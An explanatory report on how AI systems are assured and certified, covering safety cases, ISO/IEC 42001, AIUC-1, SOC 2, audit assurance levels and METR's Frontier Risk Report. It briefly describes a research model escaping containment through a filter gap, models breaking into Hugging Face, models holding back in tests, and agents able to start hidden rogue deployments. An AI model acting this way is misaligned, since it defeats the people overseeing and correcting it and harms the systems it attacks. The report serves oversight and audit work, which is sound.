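OpenAI's controls failed in 2026 in ways that an inspection of documents might not have predicted. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filter on internet address look-ups, and the company's kill switch failed. In a separate incident, models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got beyond their intended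 boundaries "despite existing controls".

Conversely, staff can perfectly operate a badly designed control. Suppose a doctor at the triage developer conscientiously signs off on every update but sees only the tool's average accuracy. The doctor will approve an update that improves the average but under-ranks stroke patients. An auditor who checked only for the doctor's signature on each update would find no exceptions.

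### Working through an assurance case

An assurance case states a single claim, sets out these kinds of evidence together, explains why they support the claim, and records the known doubts. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

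Take the claim "this developer finds and fixes serious faults before release", made about the triage developer. It first needs to be more precise. A serious fault could be one that leaves more than 2 in every 100 patients who need immediate treatment outside the top category, in any age or language group. Release could mean any update that reaches a hospital, and the claim could cover the 14 updates of the past year. The assessor then breaks the claim into parts and gathers evidence for each (all the figures here are invented):

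- The developer looks in the right places. With emergency nurses, it has listed the ways triage can go wrong, and it has a test for each.
- Its tests catch most serious faults. The assessor planted 20 faults in copies of the tool, and the developer's testers, who did not know what the assessor had planted, found 18.
- It repairs the faults it finds. Its log contains 31 serious faults, all marked as fixed before release, and the assessor retested ten of them.
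- Its testers can delay a release. Two updates went out late because testers objected, and interviews with the testers agree with the records.
- Few serious faults come to light later. Hospitals reported one.

The argument is that a developer will release few serious faults if it looks for them in the right places, finds most of them, fixes them and listens to its testers. The hospitals' reports are a check on that prediction. The argument needs all of the first four parts, so strong evidence for three can't make up for a failure in the other. For example, excellent tests don't protect patients if the sales director can overrule the testers.

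The planted faults allow a rough estimate of how many faults the developer missed. Finding 18 out of 20 suggests that the tests catch 90% of serious faults. If so, the 31 in the log came from a total of about 34, and about three reached hospitals. But 20 is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. At 68%, about 14 serious faults would have reached hospitals. The hospitals reported one. Either the tests are better than the estimate or the hospitals are missing faults, and we can't yet tell which.

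A worse problem is that the assessor could plant only faults it had thought of. If nobody considered patients who speak through an interpreter, faults affecting them would be missing from the nurses' list, the tests and the planted set, and hospitals would be unlikely to notice those faults either. Four of the five parts would then miss the same faults while appearing to support one another. The log could also be incomplete, because staff may settle embarrassing faults in private messages. And the two delays may not have hurt the developer. A delay that put a contract at risk would be better evidence that testers have real power.

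The assessor could reduce some of these doubts by asking a second group of nurses, with no link to the developer, to draw up their own list, and by following up a random sample of patients instead of waiting for complaints. Until then, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the developer finds and fixes most serious faults of the kinds it tests for, and a certificate should claim only that. Neither claim covers what the developer does when it discovers a fault after release. That would need a separate case, based largely on the developer's incident history.

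### Safety cases at OpenAI and their critics

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

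OpenAI's September guidelines, which Bu Shuqing described for a Chinese business news site in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, contain some sensible protections against wishful thinking. Once the training team has written its safety case, a colleague looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the case. The company is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, could undermine the case.

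These are still the company's judgements about its own work. Every veto holder is an OpenAI executive, and the veto will deter nobody if they never use it. An outside assessor would want to see the dissenting reports and find out how often one had changed a plan. If none had after a year, the team might be excellent or the dissent might be a formality, and the assessor would have to read the reports to tell which.

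Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, criticised earlier AI safety cases for starting too late. They said researchers had mostly written them to justify releasing a finished model, by arguing that tests had failed to find dangerous behaviour. Engineers would not accept that argument for an aircraft, because they base its safety on design decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. They also keep revising the safety case until the aircraft is retired. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism by requiring a safety case before or during training, but they don't clearly cover earlier choices, such as whether to build a particular kind of model at all.

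The York paper also identifies a published example that supports a claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence alone, without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The argument matters because a model may fail to carry out an attack in a test because it can't, because the testers prompted it badly, or because it held back, and the last two explanations have to be ruled out.

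The most general worry that Feakins and colleagues raise is "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company had already decided. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they discuss, opposes safety cases for AI altogether, arguing that they have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Such effects are plausible, since someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice the reasons why it is. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. I find the objection stronger against cases that a team writes at the end of development, under pressure to launch, than against the method itself.

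### A framework tried on two systems

Assessors also need a procedure that works in more than one organisation. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built one at Carnegie Mellon University and described it in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They required it to examine both process and outcomes, cover every stage of a system's life and everyone involved in it, give assessors clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it is usable and effective.

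In their procedure, the assessor works out who was responsible for what, interviews those people and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each aspect of the work twice, once for process and once for outcome, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system gets one of four overall grades, the first of which means the assessor had too little access to judge. This grade is useful because if a developer withholds its records, its grade shows that the assessor lacked access.

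The team tried it on a tool for labelling business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees, and on a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, where they interviewed seven people. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, who came from finance, the car industry and a non-profit.

The interviews did reveal problems. The document tool came out of pressure from leaders to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never put it into use. At the housing agency, a staff member who would use the tool wanted to know its effects on people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew, so assessors who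 rely on interviews may miss things.

Most of the experts thought the framework was sound and easy to learn, but they had only seen a ten-minute presentation of it and had not used it. One found it too high-level, another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI, and several worried that different assessors would reach different judgements. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

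Kim and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes that the framework works. They ran the trials themselves, and the grading scheme they applied to the document tool was partly based on interviews about that same tool. The firm had already retired the tool, so a good recommendation could not have improved it. Nobody knew in advance what was wrong with either system, so the trials could not show how many problems the procedure missed. The team found the experts through personal contacts and referrals, and interviewed none of the people who needed housing. The framework's first requirement is to cover both process and outcomes, but the team collected no data on outcomes in either trial. Part of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could profit from a market in AI assurance.

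The team says a proper test would randomly assign organisations to use the framework or something else, then follow them for years to see whose systems improved. A cheaper first step would be to have two assessors grade the same system separately and see how far they agree.

### Certifying the process or the outcome

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that certification has focused too much on process. In a paper published by the Digital Trust Council, they distinguish "responsible AI", which concerns how an organisation works, from "trustworthy AI", which concerns what its systems do to people. They also distinguish outputs, such as benchmark scores or a triage tool's ranking, from outcomes, such as whether a patient got treatment in time.

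Researchers compared ten instruments, including the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, so a company could satisfy all the main ones and still sell a product that helped nobody. They argue that minimum standards become the target because buyers can't recognise or reward a developer that does better. They propose tiered certificates. The lowest tier would rest on evidence that many developers already have, and higher tiers would require progressively stronger, independently checked evidence of good outcomes.

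One objection is that few organisations can measure such things yet. The paper's answer is that frontier developers already hold test results, monitoring logs, incident records and governance documents. This meets the objection only for the lowest tier, because most of these are records of process or outputs, which the paper considers insufficient evidence. Measuring benefit would take new work. To find out whether the triage tool saves lives, for example, someone would have to compare similar wards with and without it.

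For common failures, though, few kinds of evidence are better than outcomes. If 800 patients a year at a hospital need immediate treatment, a tool that meets the 98% standard should miss about 16 of them. A hospital that counted 40 misses would have good reason to stop using the tool, even if the developer's procedures were impressive.

Rare disasters are different because there are few outcomes to count. If five frontier developers each had a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that all five would operate for ten years, or 50 company-years in total, without causing one. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe. That calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, although developers keep building more capable models. Certifying on outcomes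 alone would reward a reckless company for as long as it stayed lucky.

For such risks, an assessor has to rely on process, tests and the reasoning that connects them to safety, but that reasoning also needs support. Kim and colleagues say they assumed, without testing it, that good process leads to better systems, a premise they describe as widely accepted. If the premise is wrong for some procedure, a developer could follow that procedure faithfully for years and be no safer.

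Near misses can provide some evidence of how safe a developer's systems are, because they happen more often than disasters. Each time a model gets past one barrier and another stops it, the developer learns something about how well both work. An assessor could count these events and compare them with the predictions in the developer's safety case. But the count comes from the developer's own monitoring, so a developer that monitored less closely would appear safer. The assessor would therefore have to test the monitoring before using the count.

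## How do voluntary certification schemes for AI work?

AI developers can choose between several certification schemes. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A newer one, AIUC-1, covers a single AI agent, a system that takes actions such as issuing refunds with little supervision. A hospital that confused the two could rely on a genuine certificate that doesn't cover what it needs assessed.

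### One company's route through ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong. It does not set a minimum accuracy for AI systems.

Suppose the triage developer also sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments. The developer first decides the scope of its management system, meaning which products, offices and activities the system will cover. It could include both products or only the chatbot. Including only the chatbot would shorten the audit and produce a valid certificate that did not cover the triage product.

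The developer then assesses its risks and decides how to control them. An annex to the standard lists controls the developer can adopt, on matters such as data quality, design records and information for users. Elevate Consult, a consultancy that prepares companies for the audit, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. The developer records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it has adopted, which it has left out, and why. A developer that builds all its own models, for example, might leave out a control on suppliers. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different sets of controls. Companies often keep the statement confidential, so the hospital would probably have to ask for it.

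Before the certifier arrives, the developer must carry out an internal audit, and its senior managers must review how the management system is working. The certifier then conducts an audit in two stages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, auditors review the management system's documents and design in stage 1 and check whether it operates effectively in stage 2. For the triage developer's updates, that means reading the approval procedure in stage 1 and checking some recent approvals in stage 2.

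Elevate Consult estimates that stage 1 takes one or two days for most organisations and stage 2 takes three to nine days or more, with four to 12 weeks between them. The Cloud Security Alliance estimates that stage 2 takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope.

Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity, and the general rules for certifying management systems classify each one as major or minor. If the developer had released four of last year's 14 updates without assessing their risks, that would probably be major. The developer would have to correct the problem, and the certifier would have to verify the correction before issuing a certificate. If that took more than six months, the certifier would have to repeat stage 2. A single late signature would probably be minor, and the certifier could accept a plan for dealing with it. A company can therefore be certified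 before it has fixed known minor faults, and the certificate doesn't list them.

An applicant willing to keep correcting its faults can usually get certified eventually, so people can learn little from the certificate about how serious those faults were at first.

Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. Two yearly "surveillance" audits take place before renewal. The Cloud Security Alliance describes them as abbreviated reviews that sample the controls and focus on operation, performance checks and improvement. Suppose the triage developer has adopted all 38 controls and the auditors examine 12 a year without repeating any. By the full renewal audit, they will have rechecked 24 controls, and the other 14 will have gone three years without a second check. At its present rate, the developer will also have released 42 updates by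 then.

### What the certificate attests

The scope line on the certificate describes what the auditors examined. The triage developer's might read: "The AI management system for the design and maintenance of the patient chatbot at the Leeds office, in accordance with the statement of applicability, version 3." That certificate would not cover the triage tool. A hospital buying the chatbot would want to see version 3 of the statement and to know whether engineers at another office train the model, since their work would be out of scope.

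Large companies' certificates also need careful reading. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe, but not the other AI services it sold at the time. Bedrock gives customers access to models built by other companies, including Anthropic's Claude, and the way Amazon manages the service is not evidence of how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic announced its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock could see both certificates and still have no certified figure for how often Claude makes mistakes in the bank's work.

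An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside body examined a sample of evidence and concluded that the management system, within its scope, met the standard. It does not show that any AI system is accurate or safe, and it does not replace the conformity assessment that EU law requires for some systems. The general rules also forbid a company from putting the certifier's management-system mark on a product. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers (ISO, 2025), refers anyone who wants to mark an AI product to separate standards for certifying products. A product certifier may reuse the management-system certificate to avoid repeating tests.

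### The chain above the certifier

The hospital is no more able to judge the certifier than to judge the triage tool, so national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, assess certifiers for it. They inspect certifiers' files and watch their auditors at work. The accreditation bodies also assess one another and agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, under an international arrangement long run by the International Accreditation Forum. A British hospital can therefore give an American certifier's certificate the same weight as a British one.

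ISO does not certify organizations, and accreditation is generally voluntary, so a firm without it can still sell a certificate that names ISO/IEC 42001. The hospital should look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's. It should also check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, because a certifier may be accredited only for another field, such as information security.

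Since July 2025, accreditation bodies have been able to assess these certifiers against the published version of ISO's 42006. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, explains that a new certification market needs specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff. The final draft requires knowledge of AI methods, the relevant law and the client's sector. Auditors also have to know the technical field in question, such as image recognition, and its use, such as healthcare. This knowledge can be spread across a team, so the triage developer's auditors might include one person who understands language models and another who has worked in a hospital. However, the certifier decides how much knowledge is enough, and a buyer has to trust the accreditation body to notice if the certifier requires too little.

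The draft is stricter about conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". During an audit, it may point out that something could be better but may not recommend a particular solution. Its staff may teach public courses if they use only generic, publicly available information.

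Some common services come close to what the draft forbids. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a page for prospective clients, suggests a "pre-audit gap analysis" by the certification body, so that the company can correct problems before the official process starts. The draft allows a preliminary visit if its sole purpose is to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready. It forbids a visit that takes the form of an audit or leads to company-specific advice. Whether a gap analysis is acceptable therefore depends on what the certifier does during it, which a hospital cannot see.

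Certifiers must also have insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. This requirement is much narrower than Edelman's proposal that certifiers should pay for their worst mistakes. A note in the draft excludes product liability and limits the cover to damage from breaches of organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001, so a patient injured by a bad triage ranking could not rely on it for compensation.

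Rules also govern the length of an audit. They start from the number of people involved in the AI system's life cycle and adjust for other factors. Headcount is becoming a worse guide to how much there is to audit, because a team of ten with AI coding tools may now produce more software than a team of 50 did a few years ago. Unless the adjustments make up for this, some of the most productive developers will get the shortest audits.

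The first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates were issued before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its AI-specific rules for certifiers. ANAB granted its first accreditation for 42001 in September 2024, ten months before 42006 was published, and Amazon and Anthropic both announced their certificates in between. Their certifiers had to follow the general rules for certifying management systems, but could not have followed the final AI-specific rules until a later visit.

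### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

AIUC-1 certifies a product, the AI agent. The American startup behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC planned to offer a standard, audits against it and insurance for the harm that agents cause. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared this to car insurance, where airbags can earn the owner a lower premium. An agent that passed the audit could get better insurance terms, which would give its developer a financial reason to make it safer.

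Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six domains, including security, reliability and society. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by a company that sells customer-service agents and holds the certificate, certification takes about four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists problems that some of these tests check for, including offensive content, deception, high-risk advice and answers outside the agent's intended subject.

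AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, shows how the controls fit together using the example of an agent that might make an unauthorized refund. The company has to show that it has restricted the agent to approved payment tools, limited the number or value of its transactions, and kept a record of each use. It can also require human approval for sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report gives the pass criterion, the failures, the repairs and the results of the retest, and a bank decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, might examine the company's procedure for setting such limits without anyone testing whether the agent can be made to exceed them.

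Published test totals can be hard to interpret. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced that its agents had undergone 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories, and that certification had made it possible to insure them. That is an average of about 417 tests per category. Even if an agent passed all 417 tests in a category, its true failure rate on similar attempts could be as high as 0.7% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent that faced 10,000 of these attempts a month would fail about 70 times. Real attackers may also try things that the testers didn't.

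Quarterly tests are clearly better than yearly visits, but an agent can change a lot in three months. In the same submission, AIUC recommended that banks reassess an agent after any material change, such as a new model version, a new tool or wider permissions. A customer makes such a change by connecting a certified agent to a payment system that the test did not cover.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit for certification. (AIUC did propose a definition to the Financial Stability Board.) KPMG announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have an AIUC-1 certified "AI capability". The certificate was for an agentic system of its own, so it isn't evidence about the rest of the firm's AI or about its audits.

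Zeltser is mainly concerned that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Other firms collect the remaining evidence and write the audit reports, but AIUC accredits those firms, and the vendor chooses which one to hire. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited firm in February. BSI offers an audit of a company's policies and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba has provisional accreditation until it completes an audit under observation. Accreditation bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 watch audits too, but they don't write the standard or sell insurance to the companies that pass.

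Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and inflated many ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that claims against certified agents would cost AIUC money. That does give AIUC a reason to certify carefully, but only against harms that lead to a claim. AIUC's exposure also depends on how it shares losses with its insurance partners. And an insurer can charge a risky customer more instead of turning it away. The premium might then be more informative than the certificate, because it can go up a little after each bad test result, but buyers normally see only the certificate.

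### SOC 2 and the joint offering

Kvist has likened AIUC-1 to SOC 2, which many business customers already demand from software suppliers. A Journal of Accountancy podcast (2026) describes SOC reports as examinations by certified public accountants of a service company's controls over customer data, carried out for the benefit of that company's customers. The American accountants' body, the AICPA, writes the criteria. A SOC 2 report always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

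SOC 2 produces an accountant's report and opinion rather than a certificate, though many companies call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The fuller version of the report covers a period of months and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions. It gives the hospital more information than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does, but the hospital will usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it. The report covers how the developer handles data, so it is not evidence of how well the developer's tool ranks patients.

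SOC 2 also illustrates the risk of a voluntary check becoming a routine condition of sale. The Journal of Accountancy reported in February 2026 that accountants feared a push for high-volume work would damage quality and objectivity, and that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the scheme's credibility. A supplier that needs the report only to satisfy a customer's purchasing department has little reason to pay for a more thorough one.

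In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on changes to the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). That month it also announced a joint certification with AIUC, which the partners describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to a guide for accountants, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy lists it as a pilot, with a full launch expected early in 2027, so it has no track record yet.

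The combination makes sense because an agent can pass its tests even if the company running it handles data carelessly. It would also bring in a profession with its own licensing and disciplinary rules, which AIUC-1 lacks. It wouldn't by itself separate AIUC's roles as author, tester and insurer.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An organisation's AI management system | A particular AI agent | A service company's controls over its systems and customers' data |
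| Criteria | The standard's requirements and the controls the company adopts | More than 50 controls in six domains | The AICPA's criteria for security, plus any other categories the company picks |
| Who checks | A certification body, ideally an accredited one | AIUC runs the technical tests, and an auditor it has accredited examines the other evidence | A licensed accountant |
| How often | Full audit every three years, shorter audits yearly | Audit yearly, tests at least every three months | Usually yearly, because customers expect it |
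| What a buyer can see | The certificate and its scope, and other documents on request | The certificate, and the report and latest test results on request | The report, usually under a confidentiality agreement |

### IEEE CertifAIEd and AI Verify

The engineers' association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, which assesses the ethics of an AI product in four areas: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor trained and authorised by IEEE decides which criteria matter for the product, then gathers evidence that it meets them, and a separate certifier reviews the result. For the triage tool, the assessor might ask whether nurses can find out why it ranked a patient low, or who answers for a wrong ranking. AIUC-1's testers would be more likely to try to trick the tool into a wrong ranking. IEEE also certifies people in AI ethics under the same name, so the hospital should check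 whether the developer's certificate belongs to the tool or to an employee.

Singapore's AI Verify is a testing kit that does not issue certificates. The government released it as open-source software in 2023. A company runs it on its own system, so its model and data stay in-house. The kit combines technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness with a checklist of processes, organised around 11 principles, and produces a report. It has no pass mark or required schedule, and the company decides who sees the report. A separate kit, Project Moonshot, tests large language models.

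Developers normally run AI Verify's tests on their own systems, so its reports have the weaknesses of any first-party check. The advantage is that anyone can inspect and repeat the tests. The hospital could ask the developer for the kit's settings and have its own staff run the same tests on the records of 2,000 past patients. If the results differed widely from the developer's, the hospital would learn that the reported results may not apply to its patients, which it could not have learned from a certificate on the developer's website.

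### Does a management-system certificate reward paperwork?

Critics object that management-system standards reward companies for producing documents. ISO/IEC 42001 is open to this objection because it leaves so much to the company, including its objectives and how much risk it will accept. The triage developer could decide that missing 10% of patients in danger was tolerable, record that as its target, measure the rate every month, discuss it at management reviews and meet the target. An auditor might question how the developer had arrived at 10%, but the standard contains no lower figure that the developer must meet.

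Defenders of management systems usually argue that written roles and dated records give outsiders something to check. If the developer that hid the stroke fault until the hospital renewed its contract had no such system, its staff could say afterwards that nobody had been responsible for telling customers. A management system would have required the company to name someone and keep a log of faults. To hide the fault, staff would then have had to leave it out of the log or enter a false date, and either could later be strong evidence against them.

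That defence depends on someone comparing the records with evidence from outside the company. An auditor who reads only the log will miss the omission, but one who calls three hospitals, asks when they reported problems and checks the log for those dates might catch it in an afternoon. Even the second auditor would learn little about the engineers' competence, so the certificate is better evidence of responsibility than of competence, and weak evidence of both if the audit was quick.

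Testing the product reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society controls, and advises buyers to ask what testing supports them. A buyer could similarly ask a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for one nonconformity from its last audit and the records of how the company fixed it.

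## How deeply can outsiders examine the leading AI companies?

A hospital can ask a small supplier for its audit records and buy elsewhere if the supplier refuses. Few customers have that much leverage over a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Google. To learn about these companies, outsiders depend on what the companies publish and whom they give access. In 2026 several of them let assessors study unreleased models and internal records, although each company decided how much to share.

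### What public information can show

Two scorecards compare developers without their permission. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The panel bases its grades on public documents and a questionnaire that companies can decline to answer. In the December 2025 edition, no company earned above a C+ overall, or above a D for its plans to control AI systems more capable than people.

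Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about things such as their training data and computing power. The average score in December 2025 was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

IBM's score of 95 is evidence of openness, not safety. A developer could publish full details of a badly run testing programme and still score well. The fall in the average score is hard to interpret because the researchers revised their questions and added companies between the two editions.

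When the experts who grade safety find no record of a particular test, they can't tell whether the company skipped it or kept the results private. Brundage and colleagues add that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of an evaluation, and that readers can't tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

One advantage of scorecards is that no company can veto them. If a developer promises a safety report with every new model and then releases a model without one, anyone can point it out. An assessor working under a confidentiality agreement may know far more but have less freedom to publish it.

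### Why the whole company needs an audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company because of the "abstraction error" discussed earlier. They describe several ways an auditor can be right about one component but wrong about the company.

A frontier developer runs many models at once, including research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examined only the best-known chatbot could write an accurate report and still miss the developer's most dangerous model. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model that the company did not intend to release was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and a check of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it.

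Staff may also relax a filter or give a model a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still do harm when other software links dozens of its actions together. A company may also protect its public service well but guard its research systems poorly. A thief who copied the model could then run it without the safeguards the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

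Auditors would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and the systems built on them. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for its computing power may be training a model that its auditors don't know about, or that its own managers have lost track of. Examining governance helps auditors decide how far to rely on the other evidence. For example, a test report deserves less weight if its writer's bonus depended on the launch date.

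Auditors told to examine everything may not examine any one area closely. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area if its report explains how that area relates to the rest of the company and other audits cover what it leaves out.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The same proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors have more access and spend more time. The dates in the last column are estimates from January 2026.

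| Level | Length | Access | What auditors take on the company's word | Could they rule out deception? | Feasible when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, plus some internal documents and interviews | Most of what it states about its training and practices | No | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, computing records, safety cases, incident records and interviews across departments | That the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is deliberately deceiving them | No, though they could catch carelessness and selective reporting | Early to mid-2026 |
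| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Very little, but they assume that their monitoring tools work | Mostly, except for extremely sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Almost nothing | Yes, except for wholly new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

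After three weeks of AAL-1 testing, auditors might report that they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion is close to the wording used in limited assurance, "nothing has come to our attention", and it covers one system at one moment. Brundage and colleagues concede that standards in some other fields would not count such a light check as an audit. They include it because it is still better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

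At AAL-2, auditors would gather most of the evidence themselves. They would rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare release decisions with the written rules, and confirm that the models they examined were the ones customers were using. They would probably catch a company that published only its best scores. An audit needs roughly this much access to reveal much about how responsible a developer is, because AAL-1 auditors mostly learn what a system can do. But a company secretly training another model could still pass an AAL-2 audit.

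AAL-3 auditors would see major decisions as the company made them and have continuous access to internal messages about safety. Someone other than the company would pay them, and an oversight body could inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues say that an outsider convinced that the company would take any opportunity to cheat would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit where the stakes were very high.

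AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that sceptic. It borrows from arms-control treaty verification, with unannounced inspections, tests of hardware samples for tampering, and several audit teams that share no dependencies. Such audits might one day support an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, according to the paper.

They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The higher levels depend on tools that nobody had fully developed. To rule out a hidden training run, auditors need a reliable account of how all the company's computers have been used. They also need a secure place to test valuable models, where they can't copy the model and the company can't watch the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried one such arrangement, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

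An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though these estimates are very rough. For a company that spends billions on computing, secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than price. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already can.

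The scale could easily mislead the public because it grades confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards were poor, so a company that advertised "AAL-3" without the conclusion would be telling its customers very little. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers or sell related services, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. This gives them relevant experience and also an interest in there being more audits.

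### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models internally. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write as they work.

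METR organised its findings around what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether anyone would stop them. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

METR then wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's announcement, as copied by the news aggregator backlist under the title *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the pilot, also describes the private reports.

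These terms gave METR more freedom than it had in some of its earlier work. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) disclosed that when METR reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model that year, it had to submit its account to the company for "review and approval". Under the 2026 terms, a company could keep a fact out of the public report but could not rewrite METR's conclusion. METR may still have based a conclusion on evidence that nobody else can check, in which case the public has to trust METR instead of the company.

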